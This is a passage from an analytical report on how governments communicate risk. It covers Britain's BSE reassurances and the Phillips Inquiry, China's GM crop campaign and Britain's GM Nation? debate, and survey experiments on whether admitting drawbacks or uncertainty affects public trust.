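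In spring 1988 the government asked the zoologist Sir Richard Southwood to lead a small working party on BSE. Its report, published in February 1989, relied heavily on the comparison with scrapie in sheep. People had eaten sheep from infected flocks for about two hundred years without apparent harm, and BSE looked like scrapie in a new host. The working party therefore thought it "most unlikely" that BSE would affect human health. It added that the implications would be "extremely serious" if it was wrong, and advised manufacturers to keep cattle offal out of baby food. Ministers went further in November 1989 and banned brain, spinal cord and several other organs from all human food. They presented the ban as an extra precaution that the science did not strictly require.

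In May 1990 vets announced that a domestic cat had died of a disease similar to BSE. Nobody had seen such a disease in a cat before, even though scrapie, a related disease of sheep, was widespread in Britain, so BSE could perhaps infect animals that scrapie could not. Some local authorities took beef off school menus. On 16 May the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered a beefburger to his four-year-old daughter in front of television cameras. She would not eat it, so he bit into one himself and called it delicious. The same day the chief medical officer, Sir Donald Acheson, said that everyone could eat beef safely, including children and hospital patients.

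Privately and in some of its public decisions, the government treated the safety of beef as an open question. In 1990 it set up a unit in Edinburgh to watch for changes in Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease (CJD), a known but rare human brain disease. By the winter of 1992–93 farmers were reporting about a thousand new cases of BSE a week, and two farmers with infected herds had died of CJD. Acheson's successor, Kenneth Calman, repeated the assurance about beef in March 1993. *Reflections on a long career in Neuropathology* (2026), a specialist's memoir, recalls "constant reassurances" that beef must be safe to eat because sheep were, and says that the farmers' deaths caused no concern.

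In 1995 inspectors found that some slaughterhouses were leaving pieces of spinal cord on carcasses, and the Edinburgh unit began to see CJD in unusually young people. That December the prime minister, John Major, told the Commons that there was no scientific evidence that BSE could pass to humans. On 20 March 1996 the health secretary, Stephen Dorrell, announced that ten people had developed a new form of CJD. The government's expert committee thought they had most likely caught it by eating infected beef before the 1989 offal ban. A week later the European Union banned exports of British beef.

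### How "no evidence" changed its meaning

Major's statement could have been true in 1990 as well, and people easily heard it as a finding that beef was harmless. But a lack of evidence for a harm is evidence against it only if someone has looked in a way that would probably have found it. Such a search was impossible at first for BSE, because people in Britain had been eating infected beef for only a few years, and kuru, a related brain disease in Papua New Guinea, can take decades to appear.

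Suppose, using invented figures, that a careful observer in 1990 thinks there is a 10 percent chance that BSE can infect people. She also thinks that if it can, there is only a 5 percent chance that doctors would have recognised a case by then. When she learns that they have recognised none, she should lower her estimate only to 9.5 percent. If doctors had a 90 percent chance of recognising a case, she should lower it to 1.1 percent. A minister could say "there is no evidence" in both situations.

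Two centuries of people eating sheep was much better evidence, because that is long enough for a slow disease to show itself. But it was evidence about scrapie, so it applied to beef only as far as BSE behaved like scrapie. The case of the cat weakened that link. The official BSE Inquiry (2000), led by the judge Lord Phillips, found that the government had not concealed such discoveries. But the government had not told people that BSE now seemed more likely to be transmissible to humans. People learned about the cat and then heard the same assurance as before, so they had to work out for themselves what the case implied.

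Advisers thought beef was safe provided that slaughterhouses removed the banned organs, a precaution in case BSE could infect people. The BSE Inquiry found that some official statements left out this condition and so gave the impression that BSE could not infect people. Eating a burger on television could not convey the condition either. By 1995, inspectors' reports showed that slaughterhouses did not always remove the organs.

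### The Phillips Inquiry

The Labour government elected in 1997 appointed Phillips and two colleagues that December to review events up to 20 March 1996 and to judge the response by what was known at the time. They first collected documents and heard witnesses to establish what had happened, then put possible criticisms to the individuals concerned and considered their replies. They published their report in sixteen volumes in October 2000.

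The BSE Inquiry concluded that the government had not lied about BSE. Ministers and officials believed that the risk to humans was remote, so they were preoccupied with preventing an alarmist over-reaction. The inquiry called the resulting campaign of reassurance a mistake. It thought that most of those responsible for dealing with BSE deserved credit and that the protective measures were sensible, though sometimes late or badly enforced. In a passage quoted by The Independent, it said that even people who could see the potential risk felt "in their heart of hearts" that it would never happen.

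*Britain Minimized 'Mad Cow' Illness, Report Says* (Los Angeles Times, 2000) reported that ministers and civil servants had wanted to protect beef exports as well as prevent a panic. The agriculture ministry was responsible for both food safety and the prosperity of farming, so many people assumed that it had sacrificed consumers to farmers. Phillips rejected this, finding that the ministry had no policy of favouring producers at consumers' expense. Even without such a policy, an official who knows that a scare would lower cattle prices may need stronger evidence to mention a danger than to dismiss one.

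In their recommendations, Phillips and his colleagues said that a government earns trust by being open, including about uncertainty, and that it should trust the public to respond rationally. They said uncertainty about a danger could justify action against it. They also told advisory committees not to "water down" risk assessments for fear of alarming people, which The Independent reported had happened repeatedly during the epidemic. Their judgement was drawn from one disaster, but researchers have since run experiments to test whether admitting uncertainty makes a source less credible.

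Governments followed the advice unevenly. In September 2001, as the country was recovering from a foot-and-mouth epidemic in livestock, Malcolm Ferguson-Smith, one of the inquiry's three members, complained that those in charge of the response had overlooked the inquiry's lessons. The trade publication Just Food reported him saying that the £26 million report was in danger of becoming a "doorstop". David King, who became the government's chief scientific adviser in 2000, did adopt one lesson, that chief scientists should give their advice in public so that people can check what ministers tell them. *What the COVID-19 pandemic reveals about science, policy and society* (2021) quotes him calling this his "mantra" and contrasts it with the Covid-19 briefings, where chief scientists appeared alongside politicians and may have lent credibility to political decisions.

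### Beef sales and trust

Beef sales fell by about 40 percent immediately after Dorrell's announcement, but most of the loss was temporary. In the government's yearly survey of household food, average purchases of beef and veal fell from about 120 grams per person per week in 1995 to about 100 in 1996, then rose to about 110 in 1997. Purchases had been falling by roughly six grams a year since 1990, so about six of the twenty grams lost in 1996 would have gone anyway if that trend had continued. BSE had also affected the earlier trend, since economists Michael Burton and Trevor Young estimated that publicity about the disease had reduced beef's share of the market by 4.5 percent by the end of 1993.

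Long-running polls by the company MORI and the academic British Social Attitudes survey show that trust barely fell after March 1996, though most accounts suggest a clearer effect. The BSE Inquiry said the disease had also damaged confidence in government statements about risk, and *From emergence to amplification*, a 2026 review of research on health misinformation, says the government's handling of BSE contributed to a loss of trust.

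| Share of British adults who | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| trusted ministers to tell the truth | 11% (1993) | 12% (1997) |
| trusted civil servants to tell the truth | 37% (1993) | 36% (1997) |
| trusted scientists to tell the truth | not asked | 63% (1997) |
| trusted governments to put the nation before their party, at least most of the time | 24% (1994) | 22% (1996) |

Trust in ministers was already so low that it could not fall much further. The fourth measure had stood at 33 percent in 1991, so most of its decline came before anybody knew that BSE had infected people. A currency crisis and several scandals also damaged the government in those years. By the time of MORI's 1997 poll, voters may also have been judging a new set of ministers. MORI first included scientists in 1997, so there is no true baseline for them, and it did not separate government scientists from others.

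None of these questions was about food. A person who already thought ministers lied about taxes might still have believed the chief medical officer about beef in 1993 and stopped believing him in 1996, and the surveys would not have recorded the change. The feeling of betrayal that Phillips described is plausible, and many people expressed it at the time, but nobody can say how much the reassurance reduced trust.

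### Whether the reassurance was reasonable

The government's defenders can point out that its experts did believe the risk was remote. The risk to any one person also turned out to be small. The 178 deaths were about one for every 330,000 people in a population of 58 million, most of whom had eaten beef throughout the epidemic.

Gummer's colleagues also had good reason to think that a careless statement about beef could ruin farmers and end a career. In December 1988 Edwina Currie, a junior health minister, said that most of the country's egg production was affected with salmonella. Egg sales fell by 60 percent over the next few weeks, and farmers destroyed about 400 million eggs and slaughtered some four million hens. Currie resigned within two weeks. She had exaggerated, but the danger was real, as cases of the strain concerned had quadrupled in the first half of that year.

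The low death toll is weaker support for the official reassurances than it looks, since nobody could have known it in 1990, or even just after the announcement. A projection published in *Nature* in 1997 ranged from 75 cases of vCJD to 80,000. A claim can turn out nearly right even if it was made with more confidence than the evidence justified.

Ministers could have been both calm and accurate by repeating the full warning in Southwood's report, that harm to humans was very unlikely but would be extremely serious if it happened. They could have added that this was why slaughterhouses had to remove the offal. Some people would still have stopped buying beef, but a later episode suggests that many would not have. In December 1997 the new government banned beef on the bone, citing a risk that its advisers called very small, and shoppers rushed to buy it before the ban took effect. The comparison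 is imperfect, because by then people had had nearly two years to get used to worse news.

Reassurance may also have increased the risk of infection. The BSE Inquiry found that the government had not explained the possible risk to humans to the people who had to carry out and enforce the precautions. A slaughterhouse worker who had heard on television that beef was safe had little reason to make sure every piece of spinal cord was removed. Japanese nuclear companies similarly put off safety work that might have contradicted their assurances. The British government did adopt precautions, but failed to explain their importance to those responsible for them. The number of infections this caused is unknown, but it may be small, because the expert committee traced the first ten cases to beef eaten before the offal ban.

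### The Food Standards Agency

Tony Blair had commissioned a plan for an independent food agency before he took office in 1997. The Food Standards Agency opened in April 2000, six months before Phillips reported. It took over food safety from the agriculture ministry, which continued to promote farming until the government abolished it in 2001. By law, the agency's main purpose is to protect public health and the interests of consumers. It answers to Parliament through health ministers, its board meets in public, and it may publish the advice it gives to ministers.

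Phillips found that the ministry did not favour farmers, but viewers watching Gummer with the burger could not tell whether they were seeing the minister for safe food or the minister for farmers. Separating the two roles removes that doubt even where there has been no bias. Separation alone would not have prevented the mistakes of the 1990s, because Acheson and Calman worked for the health department and had no duty to promote beef, yet they gave the same assurances as the agriculture minister. The agency's freedom to publish addresses that failure better, because outsiders can compare what ministers tell the public with the advice they received.

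There is only indirect evidence that the agency restored trust. Just Food wrote in 2001 that the agency was now giving the independent and straightforward advice that had been missing during the BSE crisis, but it cited no measurement of public opinion. In surveys that the agency commissioned from 2020, roughly three-quarters of people who knew something about it said they trusted it to do its job, far above the usual figures for ministers. These surveys can't show that trust recovered, because no such agency existed in 1995 for comparison, and the question left out people who knew nothing about the agency. Trust in ministers, as measured by MORI, had also risen from 12 percent in 1997 to 23 percent in 1999, before the agency opened.

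Evidence from Brenda Dean's independent review of the agency in 2005 was more mixed. Most of the people and organisations she consulted thought it acted independently, but many also thought it leaned towards GM food and against organic farming. By then Britain had held a national public debate about GM crops, in which people often cited BSE as a reason to doubt official assurances.

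## Genetically modified crops: China's promotion and Britain's public debate

GM crops are plants whose genes scientists have altered in the laboratory, usually so that the plant resists insects or survives weedkiller. Farmers have grown them commercially since 1996. There is far stronger evidence that approved GM foods are safe to eat than there was for beef in 1990. In 2016 the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine found no substantiated evidence that the GM crops on sale were riskier to human health than conventional ones. *Initiating the commercialization of genetically modified staple crops in China* (Mu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports no credible sign of harm after three decades of cultivation. Many people in China and Britain nevertheless distrusted the food and the governments that vouched for it. China's agriculture ministry set out to persuade them, while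 the British government paid for a national debate and promised to listen.

### The Chinese ministry's campaign

By 2014 China was importing millions of tonnes of GM soybeans a year for animal feed and cooking oil, though its own farmers could grow only GM cotton and papaya commercially. The government had certified two kinds of GM rice and one kind of GM maize as safe in 2009, but held back from planting them because it was wary of public opposition. The certificates expired in August 2014.

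The critics' best-known spokesman was Cui Yongyuan, a former presenter on state television. He spent about a million yuan of his own money on a film about GM food in the United States and released it free on China's main internet portals in March 2014. The science writer Fang Zhouzi defended GM food against him. The share of Chinese people who thought GM food safe fell from 35 percent in 2002 to 13 percent in 2012. Chon, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *From Mind to Mouth*, attribute this fall to the dispute, but the film can't explain it because it appeared two years later.

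That September the ministry announced that it would educate the public through television, newspapers and the internet. *China launches media campaign to back genetically modified crops* (Patton, 2014) reports that the ministry wanted to create "a social atmosphere which is beneficial for the healthy development" of the GM industry. The ministry put its name to its messages, but by its own account the campaign was meant to promote the industry.

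Officials also tried to persuade journalists. At a training course on GM reporting in October 2014, one official said that authoritative professional bodies should decide whether GM organisms were safe, and that they did not become unsafe because "Auntie Wang next door" said so. Zhu Xiaomin (2015), a philosopher at Peking University, describes the speech in an essay on who should have the final say about GM safety. In February 2015, China's leadership used its annual policy document on farming to call for the popularization of GM science for the first time. In state media, the *People's Daily* had denied that GM food could alter human DNA, and the news agency Xinhua had investigated and rejected a story that GM maize had lowered sperm counts, as The Western Producer reported in *China tries to convince skeptical public on GM*.

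Local bodies were still spreading the message nine years later. In October 2023, the science bureau and science association of Nanhai, a district in southern China, held a class on GM crops for civil servants as part of the popularization work that Chinese law requires. The *Pearl River Times* (2023) reported that the lecturer, Wang Zhixing of the Chinese Academy of Agricultural Sciences, told them the risks were controllable and approved GM products were as safe as traditional ones. The organisers expected officials who learned more science to set an example for everyone else.

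### Rumours and harder questions

At a press conference in April 2016, Liao Xiyuan, the head of the ministry's science and education department, said that twenty years of commercial planting had produced no confirmed food safety incident (Zhejiang Online, 2016). Wu Kongming, who chaired the national committee on GM safety, dismissed as baseless rumours internet claims that GM maize damaged the sperm of students in Guangxi, that Europeans and Americans refused to eat GM food, and that GM technology was becoming a weapon deadlier than the atom bomb (Zhejiang Online, 2016).

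Correcting false claims like these would improve the calibration of anyone who believed the correction. But some critics objected to the ministry's own conduct. In December 2010, news had spread that the website of the ministry's kindergarten promised parents non-GM cooking oil. People asked why a ministry that kept approving GM crops did not feed them to its own staff's children. Zhu was not surprised that people felt like laboratory mice when experts avoided such questions. He also pointed out that experts can judge only the technical question, while the government has to decide for the whole public and individual shoppers can still refuse to buy the food.

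The ministry was also poorly placed to reassure the public, because it both issued the safety certificates and promoted the crops. Britain's agriculture ministry had combined similar roles during the BSE crisis. Views within the Chinese state also differed. A senior national security official likened GM food to opium, while Zhang Qifa, a leading developer of GM rice, criticised the ministry for refusing to approve his strains. President Xi Jinping told a party conference in December 2013 that it was reasonable for society to have doubts about such a new technology, according to *China to Battle GMO Crop Fear From Field to Dinner Table* (2014), a news report republished by India Environment Portal.

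### What Chinese people believed in 2016

*Public perception of genetically-modified (GM) food* (Cui and Shoemaker, 2018) reports the broadest survey from the early years of the campaign. Kai Cui collected 2,063 usable questionnaires from people in every province of mainland China between May and October 2016.

| Percentage of respondents who | Yes | No | Neutral or no idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| supported GM food | 11.9 | 41.4 | 46.7 |
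| supported GM medicines | 46.8 | 12.8 | 40.4 |
| believed biologists about GM food | 23.2 | 45.5 | 31.3 |
| agreed that GM technology may be American bioterrorism, so patriots should oppose it | 13.8 | 54.4 | 31.8 |

About one person in seven therefore accepted the bioterrorism theory, although the question's wording encouraged patriotic people to say yes. The large gap between food and medicines suggests that many people objected to eating GM products more than to the technology itself.

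Cui and Shoemaker also asked about the ministry's statement that twenty years of cultivation had produced no substantiated evidence of harm. Only 11.7 percent called it authoritative, and 10.9 percent thought it concealed the truth. The other 77.4 percent chose the answer that a lack of evidence now does not mean a lack of evidence in future, so people should remain cautious. That answer is logically true, and even someone who trusted the ministry completely could have picked it, so Cui and Shoemaker go too far in concluding that the public did not see the government as a credible source on GM food. After twenty years, researchers would probably have noticed a common and severe illness, but they could have missed a small increase in an ordinary one.

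The sample was large but not random. Cui handed out the forms at finance courses he taught, and 73 percent of those who answered had been to college or graduate school, far more than in the country as a whole. Support for GM food was lowest among people with postgraduate education, at 9.5 percent. People who said they knew a lot about GM technology were somewhat more favourable, and Cui and Shoemaker recommend more public education partly for that reason. But this knowledge was self-reported, and although 11.7 percent claimed to be familiar with the principles, only 1.2 percent could identify the two crops Chinese farmers were allowed to grow.

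### Whether the campaign changed anything

In a 2002 survey of 1,005 people in five provinces, 57 percent supported GM food and 11 percent opposed it. *How labeling of genetically modified foods affects consumers' purchase intentions* (2025) describes a rise in opposition from that 11 percent to 41.4 percent despite government promotion. The two figures come from different questions put to different people, so the size of the rise is unreliable. *Attitudes in China about Crops and Foods Developed by Biotechnology* provides better evidence because it compares answers to a repeated question. The share of consumers who would follow the government's recommendation on GM food fell from 28.2 percent in 2007–08 to 15.2 percent in 2010, while the numbers of undecided and opposed consumers grew.

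That decline came before the 2014 campaign, so the campaign did not cause it. By 2016 the campaign had been running for less than two years, and opposition might have been higher without it. Survey results also depend heavily on how the question is worded. In *The Chinese public's awareness and attitudes toward genetically modified foods*, Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2019) surveyed 1,730 people in 2015 and 2016, including farmers, journalists and agricultural officials. About 40 percent accepted food with a GM label, whereas 11.9 percent of Cui's respondents said they supported GM food. People who lacked confidence in the government were less likely to accept GM-labeled food, though distrust of the food may also have lowered that confidence.

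An experiment can separate the effect of a message from other influences. In October 2023, Xin and Sheng (2025), in *Building Technological Legitimacy*, randomly divided 1,195 online respondents into four groups. One group read nothing. Each of the other three read a different message that the researchers attributed to the ministry's GM website. The messages were about strict safety checks, the maturity of Chinese GM technology, or the need to grow more soybeans at home for food security. All respondents then stated the most they would pay for five litres of various soybean oils.

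| Change in price offered, compared with no message (yuan) | GM oil | Chinese GM oil | Non-GM oil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety checks | −5.6 | −5.1 | −4.0 |
| Mature technology | +2.3 | +2.5 | −0.5 |
| Food security | +0.4 | +3.3 | −0.2 |

Without any message, people offered about 45 yuan for GM oil and 62 for non-GM oil. Reading about safety checks lowered the offer for GM oil by about 12 percent. Xin and Sheng think the reassurance reminded people of a danger they had not been considering. They advise the government to talk about food security instead, though that message had a statistically weak effect on offers for Chinese GM oil.

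Their explanation fits only part of the result, because the safety message also reduced offers for non-GM oil, and the gap between GM and non-GM oil grew by only 1.6 yuan. The message may have made people uneasy about cooking oil in general, or the group that read it may have happened to include thriftier shoppers. The results may not apply to the wider public, since 95 percent of respondents had a college education and 72 percent were aged 26 to 40. The experiment also measured prices in an imaginary shop after one reading, not how worried people are after years of lectures and news reports. Still, it does not support the idea that describing safety checks will reassure people.

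The food-security message also doesn't make people's beliefs about risk more accurate, because a shopper who pays more for the oil after reading about soybean imports has learned nothing about whether it is safe.

### Planting before agreement

China began pilot planting of GM maize and soybeans in 2021 and had expanded it to more than 1.7 million acres in eight provinces by 2024. This roughly followed the plan Liao set out at the 2016 press conference, which was to start with crops that people do not eat, move on to animal feed and ingredients for processing, and leave staple foods until last. Under that plan, the government could go ahead without first persuading people to eat GM rice.

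Newer evidence on opinion is thin. In September 2025 the Philippine newspaper Malaya (2025) quoted an analyst who said that the spread of GM crops depended partly on how Beijing dealt with "persistent public scepticism". Disappointing yields in some trials also gave farmers their own reason to doubt the crops. Researchers who interviewed 25 Chinese people aged 19 to 27 found that most neither fully supported nor completely opposed GM technology, according to ISAAA's *Study Explores GM Technology Perceptions Among Chinese Youth* (2026). They often turned first to government announcements, experts and mainstream media, but many then checked this information against social media, friends and their own experience. The sample is too small to show how common this is, but it suggests that people can use official sources a great deal without fully trusting them.

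### How Britain organised its debate

British distrust of GM food grew in the late 1990s, soon after ministers' assurances about beef had been discredited. Scientists argued in public over whether GM potatoes were safe, and retailers withdrew a GM tomato paste. In 1998 the government began trials on farms across the country to test how growing weedkiller-resistant GM crops would affect wildlife, and campaigners tried to destroy some of the fields. In 2001 an official advisory body, the Agriculture and Environment Biotechnology Commission, recommended that the government hold a wide public debate before deciding whether farmers could grow these crops commercially. The environment secretary, Margaret Beckett, agreed in July 2002, promised a balanced discussion, and ordered separate reviews of the science and the economics.

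The government paid for the debate, called *GM Nation?*, but an independent steering board ran it (FoodNavigator, *GM Nation?*, 2003). The lawyer Malcolm Grant led the board, which included members of the advisory commission and others representing the full range of opinion on GM farming. The Central Office of Information, a government agency, did much of the daily work.

The fullest account of what followed is *Difficulties in evaluating public engagement initiatives* (2005), by Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues, the debate's official evaluators. In November 2002 the organisers held nine workshops of 16 to 20 people. Eight of the workshops were for members of the public who had not been involved in the issue. The organisers wanted to find out how ordinary people thought about GM crops, so that the public's questions would shape the debate and its printed materials.

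The main debate ran for six weeks, from 3 June to 18 July 2003. Anyone could attend the meetings. Professional facilitators ran six large ones, local authorities and other organisations hosted about 40 more, and voluntary groups held over 600. The organisers' contractors estimated total attendance at 20,000, while Coghlan, in *UK public strongly rejects GM foods*, put it at 8,000 or more. People could also fill in a 13-question form about their attitudes, on paper or on the debate's website, and the board received 36,553 of these.

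The board knew that volunteers might not represent the wider public, so it recruited 77 people to reflect a broad cross-section of the population and divided them into ten discussion groups. Each group met twice, two weeks apart. Between meetings, members read the official materials and anything else they could find, and kept diaries of what they learned and whom they talked to. They filled in the form at the start of each meeting so the board could see whether their answers had changed.

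### Attitudes that hardened

The board published its report on 24 September 2003. More than half of the participants said Britain should never introduce GM crops, and only 2 percent would happily eat GM food, according to a news report reposted by GMWatch, a website opposed to GM crops. People were uneasy about more than their health, and Times Higher Education's *Better public understanding of GMOs leads to greater scepticism, finds UK study* lists widespread mistrust of the government and multinational companies among the main findings.

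The board also found that the more people engaged with GM issues, the harder their attitudes and the stronger their concerns became. This appears to be the opposite of what the deficit model predicts. But among people at the open meetings, the pattern could have arisen without anyone changing their mind, since people who already hated GM crops had more reason to read about them and attend. The 77 recruited people are a better test because they answered the same questions twice, although they were few, chose much of their own reading, and had no similar comparison group that stayed out of the discussions.

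Discussion can also increase support. Cui and Shoemaker describe a 100-minute televised debate on GM food among experts in the United States in December 2014. Support in the audience rose from 32 to 60 percent, while opposition barely changed, from 30 to 31 percent. The audience had chosen to attend, so it may not resemble the general public. The effect of learning more about GM food probably depends on who is speaking, what they say and whether the listener is deciding about a meal or a national policy.

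### Who filled in the forms

Campaigners soon treated the forms as evidence of what the whole country thought. In *The politics of GM in the UK*, Greenpeace wrote that over 37,000 people had taken part, that 86 percent firmly opposed growing GM crops, and that this result summed up the British public's rejection of the crops.

The evaluators had commissioned the polling company MORI to ask a representative sample the attitude questions on the board's form. The survey began the day after the debate ended and found that 36 percent of people opposed GM food, according to FoodNavigator's *British opposition to GM over-estimated, claims report* (2004). The difference in wording between opposing GM food and opposing GM crops is unlikely to account for a gap of 50 points.

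Differences in response rates alone can produce a gap of that size. If 36 percent of adults opposed GM crops, and one opponent in 500 sent in a form compared with one in 5,500 other adults, opponents would supply 86 percent of the forms. These response rates are invented, but they would produce a total close to the number the board received. Collecting ten times as many forms in the same way would not have made the figure more accurate. Any consultation that relies on volunteers has this problem, including Canada's on AI.

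The MORI figure does not mean that the public favoured GM food, since people who did not oppose it could have been undecided or indifferent.

### The evaluators' verdict and the organisers' defence

Rowe and colleagues judged the debate by the board's aims, by what participants wanted, and by criteria from academic research, such as whether participants were representative and whether the result influenced policy. They watched meetings, interviewed board members and collected questionnaires. Participants generally enjoyed the events and thought them fairly run, but they were not very representative of the public and were more negative about GM food. There was also too little time, and the debate had only a minor influence on policy.

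According to Hagan's *Public debate or PR stunt?*, eleven advisers helping to set up the debate called the £250,000 then set aside for it "derisory" and warned that the exercise might look like public relations. One of the evaluators later told FoodNavigator that such debates probably needed a little more money, but that careful design and enough time also mattered. In its teaching material on the debate, the Open University also calls the timetable rushed and too late.

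Participants also lacked some of the most relevant information when they debated whether to grow the crops. The government published the results of its farm trials, which examined the crops' effect on wildlife, on 16 October 2003, three months after the debate closed.

The evaluation also had weaknesses. The board had no budget for it, so the researchers offered to do it unpaid. They did not see the board's final list of objectives until after the first workshop, and many of the objectives were too vague to measure. One of the researchers had also helped write the academic criteria. These weaknesses cast little doubt on the finding about volunteers, which comes from a separate survey.

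When the report came out, Grant defended the debate as innovative and said it had provoked a remarkable response. A parliamentary committee chaired by David Curry also called it innovative in *Conduct of the GM public debate* (2003). Horlick-Jones, Walls and colleagues (2006) agreed but found important flaws. In a book on the debate, Horlick-Jones and colleagues credited it with generating widespread interest and thoughtful discussion of a complex subject.

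The board can also fairly reply that its objective, as Gaskell (2004) records in *Science policy and society*, was to inform the government about the "nature and spectrum" of public views, not to hold a referendum. A self-selected group can show what kinds of objection exist, even if it can't show how common they are. That defence would be stronger if the forms had not produced percentages, which newspapers and campaigners were bound to quote.

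### Distrust of the promoter

Half of the people Cui surveyed in China wanted to know whether GM companies had influenced the government's approvals. Even an accurate lecture on how safety tests work doesn't address that question, and a ministry that wants the industry to grow has a conflict of interest in answering it. The ministry could have published the test data and a record of its dealings with the companies for outsiders to check. In Britain, the debate let people raise the same suspicion directly, but this did not give them a reason to trust the government more.

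The different outcomes are weak evidence about which method worked better. China's government controlled both the approvals and much of the media, and it could plant GM crops while many people remained doubtful. British ministers had to face voters, and supermarkets had already shown that they would withdraw a GM product. In March 2004, following the results of the farm trials, the British government approved one GM maize in principle and rejected the GM beet and oilseed rape it had tested. The maize's owner withdrew it within weeks.

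Rowe and colleagues found no clear sign that the debate had affected policy. The government had promised to take the public's views into account but never said what findings would change its decision. Even a refusal to approve any of the crops would not have proved that ministers had listened, because they might have refused on the wildlife results alone. If Beckett had announced before the first meeting how the government would weigh public opposition against the scientific and economic reviews, participants could have checked whether the government kept its promise.

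## Experiments on framing, candour and the messenger

In Japan, Britain and China, many things besides government messages could have changed people's minds. A randomised survey experiment isolates the effect of a message. Researchers recruit hundreds or thousands of people, use a computer to randomly assign each person a message to read, and then ask everyone the same questions. Random assignment makes the groups roughly alike in age, politics and earlier opinions, so if their answers differ by more than chance would explain, the message caused the difference. The survey at the 1955 Tokyo exhibition lacked such a comparison.

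Experiments have their own weaknesses. People usually read one message, once, with nobody contradicting it, and answer questions a few minutes later. A real campaign, such as the US administration's in 2026 against warnings about AI risk, reaches people repeatedly and amid other news. Researchers seldom question people again weeks later, so they can't tell whether a change of mind lasts. Most experiments also record only what people say. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) also recorded what people did. Almost 43 percent of their respondents said they intended to sign an online petition about AI and automation, but only about 3 percent signed one.

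Some results below are in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's answers spread around the average. By a common rule of thumb, an effect of 0.2 standard deviations is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

### Admitting drawbacks

After the BSE crisis, the Phillips inquiry advised governments to be open about uncertainty. Officials may worry that candour will put people off. Petersen, Bor and colleagues tested this worry in *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines* (2021), using representative samples of Americans and Danes totalling more than 13,000 people. They compared vague messages about a vaccine with transparent ones that disclosed either its good or its bad features.

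The worry was partly justified. Learning about drawbacks made people less willing to accept the vaccine, though it raised their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance did not make people more willing either, and it lowered trust and increased belief in conspiracy theories. Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects* describes the result more strongly, reporting that vague reassurance lowered acceptance.

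A fall in acceptance is not necessarily bad. Someone who learns of a real drawback should like a vaccine a little less, and Petersen argues that officials can still reason with a person who has a reason for being hesitant. The gain in trust also fits the earlier worked example, in which a listener had no grounds to think an agency was candid until it gave a warning. But the experiments tested the immediate effect of reading a message, so they don't establish Petersen's claim that openness secures trust in the long term.

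People's own accounts also support this, though they are weaker evidence. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports a survey of 763 people who were hesitant about Covid-19 vaccines. Almost 35 percent said that what scientists and politicians had told them about Covid-19 had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general. Of these, about 91 percent blamed incomprehensible communication and about 61 percent felt that key information was missing. People are often poor judges of what changed their minds, and someone who already distrusts a vaccine may later blame the government for that distrust.

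Kerr, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence*, came closer to testing the choice that a government press office faces. They took official texts written to persuade and edited them into balanced versions that gave risks as well as benefits, stated the uncertainties and the quality of the evidence, and corrected likely misunderstandings. In April 2021 they showed vaccine texts to British adults under 50 who had not yet had a Covid-19 vaccine. The persuasive version, from the National Health Service website, simply called the vaccines safe and effective. Among the 1,959 people who read either this or the full balanced version, the two groups did not differ significantly in trust or in their intention to get vaccinated.

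The second experiment was about building a new nuclear power station. Half of its 1,034 participants read persuasive arguments from British government policy documents, and the other half read a balanced version of similar length. Readers of the balanced text put slightly more trust in the information (4.92 against 4.70 on a seven-point scale, or 0.17 standard deviations) and in its producers (0.20 standard deviations). Yet readers of the persuasive text supported the power station more strongly. A persuasive message can therefore win more support than a balanced one even when people trust it less, and a ministry that measures only support will not notice the lower trust.

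In both experiments, the balanced text gained the most trust among people who already doubted vaccines or nuclear power, the main audience for a reassuring campaign. But Kerr and colleagues had no group that read nothing about nuclear power, so they can't tell whether the persuasive text raised support for it or the balanced text lowered it.

### Stating a range

Candour about AI mostly means admitting how little anyone knows, rather than listing side effects. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments with 4,249 people in total. In the first experiment, each person read a short text about British unemployment, the number of tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. One group saw a single figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Another also saw a range, "minimum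 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000". A third saw the figure and a sentence saying there was some uncertainty and the figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

The table pools the four experiments and compares each way of stating uncertainty with giving the figure alone.

| Effect, in standard deviations | Numerical range | Statement in words |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the figure seemed | +0.43 | +0.88 |
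| Trust in the figure | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

Readers noticed the range and trusted the figure a little less, which is reasonable, but their trust in the people who produced it hardly changed. The statement in words reduced trust more. Van der Bles and colleagues suggest that a range is precise enough not to look like incompetence. Merely calling a figure "estimated" had no detectable effect, even on how uncertain the figure seemed, so an official who uses only that word has not really told people about the uncertainty. The results were similar for migration figures, whatever people thought about immigration.

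The team also tested this on the live BBC News website in October 2019. Readers of a story about unemployment saw the rate as 3.9 percent, as an estimated 3.9 percent, or as an estimated 3.9 percent "(between 3.7% and 4.1%)". Among the 1,531 who answered questions afterwards, the range made the figure seem slightly less certain (0.19 standard deviations) but did not significantly change trust in the figure or the statisticians. These readers already trusted the statisticians, so the result may not apply to a government that people distrust. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger experiment, in which 10,519 people saw Covid-19 statistics. It found that a range may slightly lower trust in the number but, again, does not affect trust in its source.

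The second experiment tested whether people notice how wide a range is, which matters more for calibration than any of the findings about trust. Some people saw a range half as wide as the original and others saw one twice as wide, but this fourfold difference did not make the figure seem significantly more uncertain. Changing "slightly higher or lower" to "a lot higher or lower" made no significant difference either. Readers seem to have noticed that the figure was uncertain, but not how uncertain it was. If the same is true of AI, an official who says that expert estimates of the risk of a catastrophe vary enormously may leave much the same impression as one who says that they vary a little.

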